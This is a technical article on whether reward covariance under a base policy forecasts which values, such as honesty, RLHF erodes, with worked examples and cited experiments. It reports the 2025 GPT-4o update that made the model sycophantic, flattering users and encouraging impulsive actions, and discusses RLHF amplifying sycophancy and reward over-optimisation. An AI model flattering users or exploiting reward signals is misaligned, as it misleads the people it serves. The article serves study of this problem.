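# Can the covariance between rewards predict which values training will erode?

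## What does it mean for two rewards to conflict in a model's answers?

Reward covariance measures whether a language model's answers that score high on one quality, such as user approval, also tend to score high on another, such as honesty. Companies train chatbots to raise scores like these, usually several at once. If the answers that users like best tend to be less honest, training for approval could make the chatbot less honest. Anyone who computed the covariance before training would have reason to expect this.

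### How scores train a language model

A language model receives a text, the *prompt*, and assigns a probability to every possible answer. It then draws one answer at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Each draw is a *sampled answer*. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the actions are whole answers. The *base policy* is the model before the training step being studied. It has usually already learned to answer questions, unlike the raw "base model" produced by training on web text.

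Training by reward requires a number for every answer. A program can supply that number for arithmetic, but no program can check whether advice is tactful. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a person or another AI model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use many of these choices to train a *reward model*, typically a language model with an added output that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer.

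The usual training method assumes the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula for the outcome of pairwise contests. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities. A score of 4 has no meaning by itself, so a 4 from an honesty model isn't comparable to a 4 from an approval model.

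*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) combines these pieces. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on comparisons, and finally let the policy answer a large set of prompts while an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. By 2026, in Lambert's account, it was one part of a longer process that also included reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Developers with several scores often add them up with weights, and the sum is then the *trained reward*. A *watched value* is a score they track to see if it falls, whether or not it is part of that sum. "Value" here means a quality such as honesty or harmlessness, not the numerical estimate of future reward that the word also denotes in reinforcement learning.

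A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that moves far enough can reach answers that score well and read badly. Most implementations therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*: for answers drawn from the trained policy, it is the average logarithm of the ratio between their new and their old probability. If training leaves the policy as it was, the divergence is zero. If training doubles the probability of one half of the answers and never produces the other half, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For each prompt, training then tries to maximize

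average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy.

Here β stands for *optimization pressure*. A large β weakens the penalty, so training favours high reward more strongly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this form of the objective. Lambert, like much of the literature, multiplies the penalty by β, so a large β means less pressure.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to a single prompt. It calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

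A reward model can also change what users see without any training. In *best-of-N* sampling, a developer draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The policy's weights, the internal numbers that training would adjust, stay the same. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β, because the chosen answer tends to have a higher reward.

### Covariance on five answers

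Suppose a user writes "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, isn't it?" The table shows five invented answers, each with invented scores from 0 to 10 for user approval and honesty.

| Answer | Approval | Honesty | Approval minus its mean | Honesty minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and praises the user's knowledge | 9 | 2 | 3 | −3 | −9 |
| Remarks that many people believe so, and leaves it there | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
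| Agrees, but only for clear nights | 6 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Corrects the claim kindly and explains why | 5 | 8 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Corrects the claim in one curt sentence | 3 | 6 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| **Mean** | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | **−3** |

The *covariance* is the average of the last column. For every answer, one takes the distance of each score from its own mean and multiplies the two distances. An answer that lies above the mean on one score and below it on the other contributes a negative product. The five products add up to −15, and −15 divided by 5 gives a covariance of −3. (Statisticians who want to estimate the covariance of all possible answers from these five would divide by 4 instead.)

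The number −3 depends on the scales. If approval ran from 0 to 100, the covariance would be −30. *Correlation* removes this dependence by dividing the covariance by both standard deviations, which measure how widely each score spreads around its mean. Both are 2 here, so the correlation is −3 / (2 × 2) = −0.75, on a scale from −1 to 1. Correlation is better for comparing one pair of scores with another, but it leaves out the spread. The correlation can be −0.75 even when honesty hardly varies among the sampled answers. Preferring the well-liked answers would then reduce honesty very little, and the covariance would reflect this by being close to zero.

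Best-of-5 sampling by approval would return the first answer, which has an honesty of 2, while a random draw from the five has an average honesty of 5. A negative covariance is supposed to predict this kind of loss. It describes an overall tendency, so some pairs of answers can be exceptions. The kind correction, for example, scores higher than the curt one on both approval and honesty. Covariance also measures only linear relationships. If honesty were low at both extremes of approval and high in the middle, the covariance could be zero even though the two scores are related.

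### Conflict in principle, in the scores and in training

Researchers speak of conflict between values in at least three senses, and an argument that slides from one to another can go badly wrong.

Two values conflict in principle when some request has no answer that serves both in full. The usual example is a request for help with something dangerous, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) starts from the observation that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Whether two values do conflict depends on the request. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) illustrates this with helpfulness and honesty. When the question was how to scan files automatically for credit card numbers, the part of the system trained for helpfulness produced a usable script, but it contained a factual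 mistake and printed the card numbers on the screen. The part trained for honesty avoided both faults, and combining the two parts gave an answer that was clear and sound. When the question was what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract, however, the helpful version added speculation that the source passage did not support, while the honest version kept to the passage and offered less interpretation. One can find such conflicts by thinking about requests, without running any model.

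Disagreement between two reward models on sampled answers is measured for a particular pair of reward models and a particular policy, so it can appear even where the values themselves seem compatible. For example, the idea of a good summary doesn't conflict with faithfulness to the original text. But *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared a reward model for summary quality with one for faithfulness, on summaries from a model trained for neither, and found that they put a pair of summaries in the same order only 43.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The rank correlation, computed on the order of the scores, was −0.191. Using a different reward model for summary quality barely changed the result (43.8% and −0.185). This disagreement is weak, close to no relation at all, and much weaker than in the table of five answers, where only two of the ten possible pairs have the same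 order on both scores. Even so, the correlation is negative, which would have been hard to predict from the values alone. A flaw in either reward model could produce such a result, and so could some habit of the policy. Conversely, two values can conflict deeply in principle without the reward models disagreeing, if the policy gives nearly the same answer every time.

Finally, the average score of a watched value can fall during training, which is called *erosion*. A well-known case is the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change in the update had looked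 beneficial alone, but the company later believed that this signal and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Whether training erodes a value depends as much on the starting model as on the list of values being rewarded. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small open models on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and tried ten ways of combining the three scores. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly all ten methods while conciseness and clarity improved. On Qwen3-1.7B, a later model of similar size, all three scores improved under eight of the ten. The objectives were the same for both models, so the meanings of accuracy and conciseness can't explain the difference.

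There is a mathematical reason to expect that disagreement between reward models on the base policy's answers predicts which values training will erode. Shapira and colleagues prove that a covariance under the base policy sets the direction in which an idealized form of RLHF shifts a behaviour. Real training departs from this ideal, and the evidence is mixed. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured the correlation between two scores before training, then trained models for both at several weightings. For helpfulness and correctness, in a dataset rated by humans, the correlation was 0.98, and both scores rose at every weighting. For helpfulness and truthfulness, in a dataset rated by GPT-4, the correlation was also high, at 0.81, but truthfulness fell at every weighting.

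That failure is hard to interpret. The trained models had started giving long, repetitive answers, and when Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed the repetition, the scores for both qualities rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Some of the apparent loss of truthfulness was therefore probably due to the scoring model giving repetitive text lower scores. Their correlation also used one answer to each of 400 prompts, so it compared answers to different questions, whereas the table above compares answers to the same question.

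### What a warning sign has to do

A warning is useful only if it comes before the training run. In the GPT-4o case, the checks came after training and failed to catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy. The company released the update and began to withdraw it within days. Even when such checks work, someone has already paid for the training run, whereas a covariance needs only sampled answers and their scores. Like those evaluations, though, it covers only values that somebody has thought to score.

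The warning also has to get the direction right, both for values that will hold up and for those that will fall. A method that flags every value would never miss a case of erosion, but developers would soon ignore it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a demanding test of direction in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They altered a reward model to give more or less credit for features such as headers, list markers and closing summaries, and tried to forecast how a policy with 1.7 billion parameters would respond. Before any training run, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts at each of six starting points, and computed the covariance between every feature and the change in reward. They then ran training 54 times. Two of the eight altered reward models drove many answers up to the length limit, so the researchers excluded both under a rule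 fixed in advance. That left 24 changes to forecast. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign at all six starting points, and all 20 went in the predicted direction.

A developer also needs to know roughly how large the changes will be, since they may accept a slight loss of honesty for a large gain in helpfulness but would refuse a large loss for a slight gain. Covariance is less useful for this than it may seem. In the same experiment, it accounted for 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length after 200 training steps, but only after Wang and colleagues had used the results to fit a multiplier for each feature, which converts covariance into actual change. When they applied the same multipliers to three ordinary upgrades of the reward model, the share was 66%. That is still a good forecast, but it requires multipliers from earlier runs.

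Such a forecast can become wrong as training continues. Wang and colleagues also forecast what they call *rent*, the gap between the reward that training raises and the reward from stronger, more trustworthy models. Over steps 20 to 30, the covariance ranked the six remaining alterations almost perfectly by their effect on rent, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, which means the order was mostly reversed. The forecast order of the three ordinary upgrades still held at step 200.

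## Why would covariance predict what training changes?

Training by reward raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others. If we knew the new probability of every answer, we could calculate the new average honesty. For the idealized objective above (average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence), a formula gives those probabilities, and the covariance rule follows from it in a few lines.

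### How the objective reweights answers

Suppose that training could set the probability of each answer to a prompt independently. The setting that maximizes the objective is

new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over answers from the base policy. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

To see why no other setting does better, call the policy in this formula π\* and take any policy π. Writing out the KL divergence of π from π\* and rearranging gives

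average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π from base) = (1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(π from π\*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, ln Z depends only on the base policy, the reward and β, so it is the same for every π. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose, for example, that the base policy gives each of the five answers about the Great Wall a probability of 20%, that training rewards only approval, and that β is 0.2.

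| Answer | Approval | Honesty | exp(0.2 × approval) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and praises the user's knowledge | 9 | 2 | 6.05 | 33.7% |
| Remarks that many people believe so | 7 | 5 | 4.06 | 22.6% |
| Agrees, but only for clear nights | 6 | 4 | 3.32 | 18.5% |
| Corrects the claim kindly | 5 | 8 | 2.72 | 15.1% |
| Corrects the claim curtly | 3 | 6 | 1.82 | 10.1% |

Average honesty falls from 5 to 4.36. Adding a constant to every score again changes nothing, but doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the reward.

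### From weights to covariance

Let g be the score for the watched value and let w stand for the weight exp(β × reward). The average of g under the new policy is the base policy's average of g × w, divided by Z. By the definition of covariance, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the average of w is Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z.

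Shapira and colleagues prove that this holds exactly for any bounded score g and any β above zero. In the example, the covariance of honesty with the weights is −2.30 and Z is 3.59, so honesty falls by 2.30/3.59 = 0.64.

This version still contains β inside the exponential, so a developer would have to choose β before computing anything. When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward. The constant 1 has no covariance with anything, and Z is close to 1, so

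change in the average of g ≈ β × Cov(g, reward).

Here the covariance is the −3 from the original table, so the predicted change is 0.2 × −3 = −0.6, close to the exact −0.64. The rule applies to each prompt separately, so the average change over prompts depends on the average covariance within prompts, and differences between prompts drop out. If a reward model scores all recipes higher than all poems, that difference doesn't push the policy in any direction, because training can't turn a request for a poem into a request for a recipe.

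Shapira and colleagues also show that if the averaged covariance is positive, the average of g always rises when pressure is below some level. The same argument applied to −g shows that if the covariance is negative, the average of g falls when pressure is low enough. The theorem doesn't give a value for that level, and above it the direction of change can reverse, as a later section discusses.

The approximation becomes less accurate because the covariance changes as the policy changes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives the exact relation: as the pressure increases, the average of any score changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the advantage under the current policy. The total change is the sum of these small steps, but a measurement on the base policy gives only the initial rate. At β = 0.2, the covariance between honesty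 and approval among the reweighted answers is −3.29, so honesty falls slightly faster than the initial rate implies. At β = 1, the flattering first answer has 83% of the probability, so little variation remains and the covariance has shrunk to −1.12. Honesty has fallen by 2.48, where the approximation predicts 3.

The reweighting formula describes an ideal. According to Shapira and colleagues, algorithms such as *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), long the standard choice for RLHF, are meant to approximate it but do so only near convergence and with a sufficiently flexible model.

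### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the rule, which needs no assumption about an optimizer. Define the *reward quantile* U of an answer as the probability that a fresh answer from the base policy scores no higher. A given answer wins if it comes up in one of the N draws and the other N − 1 answers all score lower. Ignoring ties, this happens with a probability of

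N × base probability × U^(N−1).

So best-of-N also multiplies every base probability by a weight, this time N × U^(N−1), whose average is already 1. The same algebra as before then yields the result of Shapira and colleagues:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

With N = 2, the change is twice the covariance between the watched value and the reward quantile. The quantiles of the five answers, from most to least liked, are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their covariance with honesty is −0.44, so drawing two answers independently and keeping the better-liked one lowers average honesty by 0.88, which is more than training with β = 0.2 does.

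Only the order of the rewards matters in best-of-N sampling. Squaring all the approval scores would not change which answer is chosen, but it would greatly increase the weights exp(β × reward) at the top of the scale. Two reward models that rank every answer identically can therefore have the same effect in best-of-N sampling but different effects in training.

### The shift in standard units

Since β depends on the scale of the reward, it is hard to compare across training runs. The KL divergence doesn't have this problem, and developers routinely record it. To bring it in, write the covariance as correlation × SD(g) × SD(reward), where SD is the standard deviation. The change in g, measured in its own standard deviations, is then about

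correlation × β × SD(reward).

For small β, the KL divergence of the reweighted policy is about β² × Var(reward) / 2, where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Solving for β × SD(reward) gives √(2 × KL), and so

change in g, in standard deviations ≈ correlation × √(2 × KL).

If the two scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, as does every weighted sum of them), the formula is exact at any pressure. Multiplying the reward's bell curve by exp(β × reward) shifts it by β × Var(reward) without changing its width, and the average of g shifts in proportion.

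With a correlation of −0.2 and a KL divergence of 2 nats, the trained reward rises by √(2 × 2) = 2 standard deviations and the watched value falls by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations. An average answer after training would then sit at about the 34th percentile of the base policy's answers on that value. A correlation that looks negligible in a scatter plot can thus lead to a visible loss, because training moves the reward so far. Best-of-19 sampling also produces a divergence of about 2 nats. The highest of 19 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, which would make the loss 0.37 standard deviations.

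The square root also means that the reward rises fastest early in training. The first half nat raises a normal reward by one standard deviation, and the next standard deviation takes another nat and a half. No policy at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, whatever method produced it, can move a normal score by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. The watched value moves by this maximum multiplied by its correlation with the reward.

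Real scores are often far from normally distributed. The divergence also varies between prompts, so putting its average into the formula somewhat overstates the typical shift, because the average of square roots is smaller than the square root of the average.

### When answers fall into two groups

Many behaviours are a matter of yes or no: an answer agrees with the user's false belief, or it doesn't. If a share p of the base policy's answers agrees, and agreement earns an extra reward of d on average, the covariance between agreement and reward is

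p × (1 − p) × d.

Suppose 30% of answers agree, and they earn 0.5 more reward on average than the rest. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, so at β = 0.2 the predicted rise in the share of agreeing answers is 0.2 × 0.105 = 0.021. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and so do all the rest, the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2 × 0.5) = 1.105. The share then rises from 0.3 to 0.3214, so the prediction is off by about 0.0004.

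If only 1% of answers agree and the bonus stays the same, the covariance drops to 0.00495 and the share of agreeing answers rises from 1% to about 1.1%. The rise is small because the policy produces so few agreeing answers for the bonus to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude that training has little sycophancy to amplify when the base policy reliably gives the correct answer, whatever the user believes.

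Strong pressure can still make a rare behaviour common. With β = 10, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 148, and a share of 1% becomes 60%. The covariance rule predicts a rise of only 5 percentage points. This policy is about 2.1 nats from the base, slightly more than in the example with normal scores, and the formula in standard units predicts a rise of about 20 points. Both forecasts have the right sign but badly underestimate the size, because the scores for a behaviour that almost never occurs are far from a bell curve.

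Ordinary training may be slower than the ideal for rare behaviours. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out how GRPO changes the share of wrong answers, p, when a single adjustable number per prompt controls it. For a given gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers, the speed is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), while in the reweighting formula it is proportional to p(1 − p). Both move the share in the same direction, but going from a share of 30% to 1% would slow the ideal process by a factor of 21 and GRPO in this model by a factor of 450.

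Rad and colleagues also ran an experiment that in effect tests whether the sign of the covariance predicts the direction in which a value changes, with correctness as the value. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on Python programming tasks and deliberately corrupted the pass/fail results. Their theory depends on J, the share of correct programs that the grader passes minus the share of wrong programs that it passes. The covariance between reward and correctness is p(1 − p) × J, where p is the share of programs that are correct, so it has the same sign as J. Accuracy on new problems improved with training when J was positive, even if the grader made many mistakes, and deteriorated when J was negative, as the covariance predicted.

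### The same equation in biology

Evolutionary biologists have used this mathematics since 1970, when George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes in a population. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, explains it with a shopper choosing apples. Three apples have qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with an average of 0.5, and the shopper takes only the best. Each apple has a *fitness*, its share of the population afterwards divided by its share before: 3 for the chosen apple and 0 for the others. The covariance between fitness and quality is 0.4, and the average quality indeed rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the shopper's handling also bruises every apple and lowers its quality by 0.05, the total rise is only 0.35. The full equation contains both effects:

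change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) + average of (fitness × change in the trait itself).

For a language model, the answers are the apples. An answer's fitness is its new probability divided by its old one, which in the ideal case is exp(β × reward) / Z. The trait is the answer's score on the watched value, such as honesty. As long as the scoring model stays fixed, training doesn't change an answer's score, so nothing corresponds to bruising and only the covariance remains. This is Shapira and colleagues' identity in biological terms.

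Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses Price's equation to relate natural selection to many learning algorithms, and stresses that the equation by itself is only a notation for change. It defines fitness as the change in frequency that actually occurred, so no experiment could contradict it. Frank adds that fitness can differ from performance when another force constrains the changes in frequency. In a language model, the constraint is the network, whose answers share parameters, so raising the probability of one answer also alters the probabilities of others. The covariance rule's forecast therefore assumes that training changes probabilities roughly as reweighting by exp(β × reward) would. This assumption can be false, and experiments on the rule test it.

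### Why the reward itself has to vary

If the watched value is the trained reward itself, its covariance with the reward is its variance, and the rule becomes

change in average reward ≈ β × Var(reward).

In the Great Wall example, the variance of approval is 4, so the predicted gain is 0.8 when β = 0.2, and the exact gain is 0.78. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce will hardly change the policy, even if it ranks the answers perfectly.

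*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for actual gradient training of language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance under the initial policy. If the variance were a thousand times smaller, this minimum time would be ten times longer. The same bound holds for any other score, including the "ground truth" that the reward model is supposed to represent, so low reward variance slows erosion as well as improvement.

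In the main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, and used a strong reward model as the ground truth. They built five ordinary reward models from different mixtures of data, and a sixth that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them very similar scores. All the scores were on a common scale. After one pass through the training prompts, the reward models' variance correlated at 0.982 with the rise in the trained reward and at 0.834 with the rise in the ground truth. Accuracy on the policy's own answers, the usual kind of measure for a reward model, correlated at −0.283 with the rise in the ground truth. Training with the perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised the ground truth less than training with models that ranked only about two thirds of the pairs correctly.

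These coefficients come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to make the point, so the negative figure for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the rise in the ground truth (0.940) than either did alone. The covariance rule suggests why, because under it the ground truth should rise according to its covariance with the trained reward. That covariance depends on both how far the two agree and how much the trained reward varies. Razin and colleagues also found that the advantage of a high-variance reward model was temporary. With longer training, the ground truth levelled off sooner and sometimes declined.

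### A check on answer length

Testing the rule on honesty requires a model to score honesty, so a forecast could fail because of errors in the scores rather than a flaw in the rule. Testing it on answer length avoids this problem because a program can count the words.

The classic study is *A Long Way to Go* by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They used PPO to train versions of Llama-7B, an early open model, on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). For each reward model, they calculated the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight answers to the same prompt. Besides standard reward models, they also tried several ways to make the reward depend less on length. One balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. Another added pairs in which the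 losing answer belonged to a different prompt, and a third used a subset of the data selected by the reward model's confidence. The table gives the correlation and the average length after training in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Reward model | WebGPT (100 tokens before) | Stack (203 before) | RLCD (59 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72; 230 | 0.55; 257 | 0.67; 94 |
| Balanced by length | −0.13; no length reported | −0.09; 148 | 0.62; 82 |
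| Added mismatched pairs | 0.35; 139 | 0.37; 256 | 0.43; 112 |
| Subset by confidence | 0.67; 141 | 0.31; 244 | 0.57; 97 |

In all eleven runs with a reported length, the sign of the reward model's correlation with length matches the direction in which length changed. Ten of these matches are weaker evidence, because RLHF often lengthens answers and a forecaster who always predicted "longer" would have got them right too. The other run, on Stack, is more informative because the balanced reward model had a slightly negative correlation with length and the answers became 55 tokens shorter.

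The correlation poorly predicts the size of the change. That correlation of −0.09 accompanied a change about as large as the one at 0.55. On WebGPT, a correlation of 0.72 accompanied 130 extra tokens, while one of 0.67 accompanied only 41. On RLCD, the reward model with the weakest correlation produced the longest answers. Some of this is expected, because the size should also depend on how far each run moved the policy, and reward models with different strengths will move it by different amounts. Wang and colleagues' later experiment, described in the previous section, got usable estimates for length, but only with a multiplier fitted to earlier runs.

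To see how the policies had earned their higher rewards, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token length groups and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, improvement within the groups accounted for only 2% of the total gain. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers, which the reward model had scored higher all along. This is selection in Price's sense, because training changed how often the policy gave each kind of answer, while the answers of each kind hardly improved. The share of the gain within groups was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where many answers were already near the length limit before training.

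### A check on policy entropy

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is the average of −ln(probability), so it is zero when one option is certain and high when many options are about equally likely. Like length, it needs no reward model. It also matters to every other forecast, because a policy with little entropy gives less varied answers, so training has less to select from.

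Entropy fits the covariance rule if we treat an answer's log-probability as the watched value. When probable answers also earn high rewards, training concentrates probability on them and entropy falls. When rare answers earn the high rewards, probability spreads out and entropy rises. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the threshold for a single token. To first order, rewarding a token lowers the entropy H if the token's probability is above exp(−H) and raises it if the probability is below. When the entropy is 1 nat, the threshold is about 37%.

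Unlike an answer's honesty, its log-probability changes during training, as the quality of the bruised apples does. In a very small step the effect of this change averages out to zero, but in larger steps it doesn't. *Exploration vs Exploitation* corrects for this by including −β times the variance of the advantage in the rate at which entropy changes, a term that always pulls entropy down. The Great Wall answers are an extreme case because all five start with the same probability, so log-probability has no covariance with approval, yet at β = 0.2 the entropy drops from 1.61 to 1.53 nats.

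Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, set out to explain why entropy collapses when models learn from checkable rewards. In runs with 11 models, 73% of the loss of entropy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Their explanation begins with *logits*, the raw numbers that a network assigns to possible tokens and then converts into probabilities. To first order,

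change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log-probability, change in logit).

A second step links the logits to the reward. Under the reweighting formula, each option's logit would rise in proportion to that option's advantage. In the paper's derivation, ordinary gradient training also multiplies the rise by the option's probability, which is another reason it changes rare behaviours so slowly.

To check the result, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They treated each whole answer as one option, computed the covariance within the answers to each prompt, and averaged over prompts. The covariance was large at first, when entropy fell fast, then settled at a lower level as the fall slowed. It stayed positive throughout, and entropy kept falling. The two curves they show have similar shapes, which is weaker evidence than the exact match they describe.

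Their intervention is stronger evidence. At the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariances averaged 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues added a KL penalty to the highest-covariance tokens, at most 0.2% of the total. Entropy then stayed more than ten times higher than the level where it had flattened out under ordinary GRPO. A penalty on so few tokens could hardly have done this unless those tokens were causing much of the collapse.

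A direct replication was less successful. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five settings and compared the change in entropy with two versions of the covariance, one with the extra factor of probability and one without. The quantities fluctuated considerably, and the rank correlations between them were generally small. Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimizer is the reason. The theory assumes that each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, but developers normally train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients.

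A more recent experiment supports this explanation. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms and excluded one run that had collapsed. For the other 11 runs, they computed the covariance between log-probability and the actual logit changes from one checkpoint to the next. The result had the same sign as the change in entropy in 42 of 44 cases, with a correlation of 0.968 and a typical error of about 13%. This can't serve as a forecast, because the logit changes are known only after training. But the covariance formula holds closely for the changes that training actually makes, so the forecast in Jin's experiment went wrong by assuming that those changes are proportional to the advantage.

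## How is the covariance measured, and how many samples does it take?

The covariance rule applies to each prompt separately, so a forecast needs several answers to each of many prompts. A developer can use the following procedure to forecast whether training for approval will erode honesty.

1. Draw prompts at random from those that training will use.
2. Sample n answers to each prompt from the current policy, with the same randomness settings as in training.
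3. Score every answer with every reward model.
4. For each prompt, subtract the mean of its answers' scores from each score. Multiply the two centred scores of each answer, add up the products and divide by n − 1.
5. Average these covariances over prompts.
6. Repeat as training changes the policy.

In the Great Wall example, we divided by 5 because the five answers made up the whole policy. In a sample, the mean comes from the same answers as the scores, which makes the products too small on average. Dividing by n − 1 corrects for this. With two answers per prompt, dividing by n instead would halve the estimated covariance.

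The prompts should match those used in training because how the scores behave depends on them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models' accuracy on a test set with how far the resulting policies fell short. For policies trained with PPO, the link between the two weakened steadily as the researchers reworded more of the test prompts.

If the trained reward is a weighted sum of several rewards, its covariance with honesty is the same weighted sum of their covariances with honesty. The developer can therefore try other weights without sampling again.

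### Why the scores need centring within prompts

Suppose a policy receives one benign and one dangerous request, and gives two equally likely answers to each.

| Prompt | Helpful | Harmless | Helpful minus prompt mean | Harmless minus prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Benign | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dangerous | −2 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dangerous | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

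Pooling all four answers gives a covariance of 6 and a correlation of +0.92, as if helpfulness and harmlessness went together. Within each prompt, the covariance is −0.25 and the correlation is −1. The two results fit together because

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance of the prompt means,

which here is 6 = −0.25 + 6.25. The large positive term reflects only that both reward models give the benign request higher scores.

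Training changes how likely each answer to a prompt is, but not how often each prompt appears. Rewarding helpfulness with β = 0.2 raises the probability of the more helpful answer to each prompt from 50% to 55%, and average harmlessness falls by 0.05, as the within-prompt covariance predicts. The pooled covariance predicts a rise of 1.2, but no reweighting of these answers could raise average harmlessness by more than 0.5.

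The prompt means can also be arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that Bradley-Terry training uses only score differences, so it leaves a separate constant for each prompt undetermined. Subtracting 10 from both helpfulness scores for the benign request would not change any comparison between its answers, but it would change the pooled correlation from +0.92 to −1.

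Centring discards information that is useful for other purposes, such as filtering a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to pick the best 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. When they subtracted the mean score of other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score, the human helpfulness ratings of the chosen answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, for all six open reward models in the main test. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly captured this. Prompt means are therefore worth keeping when filtering a dataset, although they should be removed when forecasting the effect of training.

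Some training algorithms subtract the mean reward of a batch of prompts, so answers to easy prompts tend to get positive advantages. The within-prompt covariance is still the right one to use for these algorithms, because a bonus shared by all the answers to a prompt favours none of them on average.

With only one answer per prompt, as in Tsoi and Dönmez's measurements, nobody can separate the two parts of the pooled covariance.

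### How many answers, and to how many prompts?

Suppose both scores have a variance of 1 within each prompt, so covariance and correlation are equal, and the true covariance is −0.1. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, this would lower the watched value by about 0.2 standard deviations, which a developer would probably want to know in advance.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For normally distributed scores, a correlation ρ estimated from N independent answers has a standard error of about

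(1 − ρ²) / √N.

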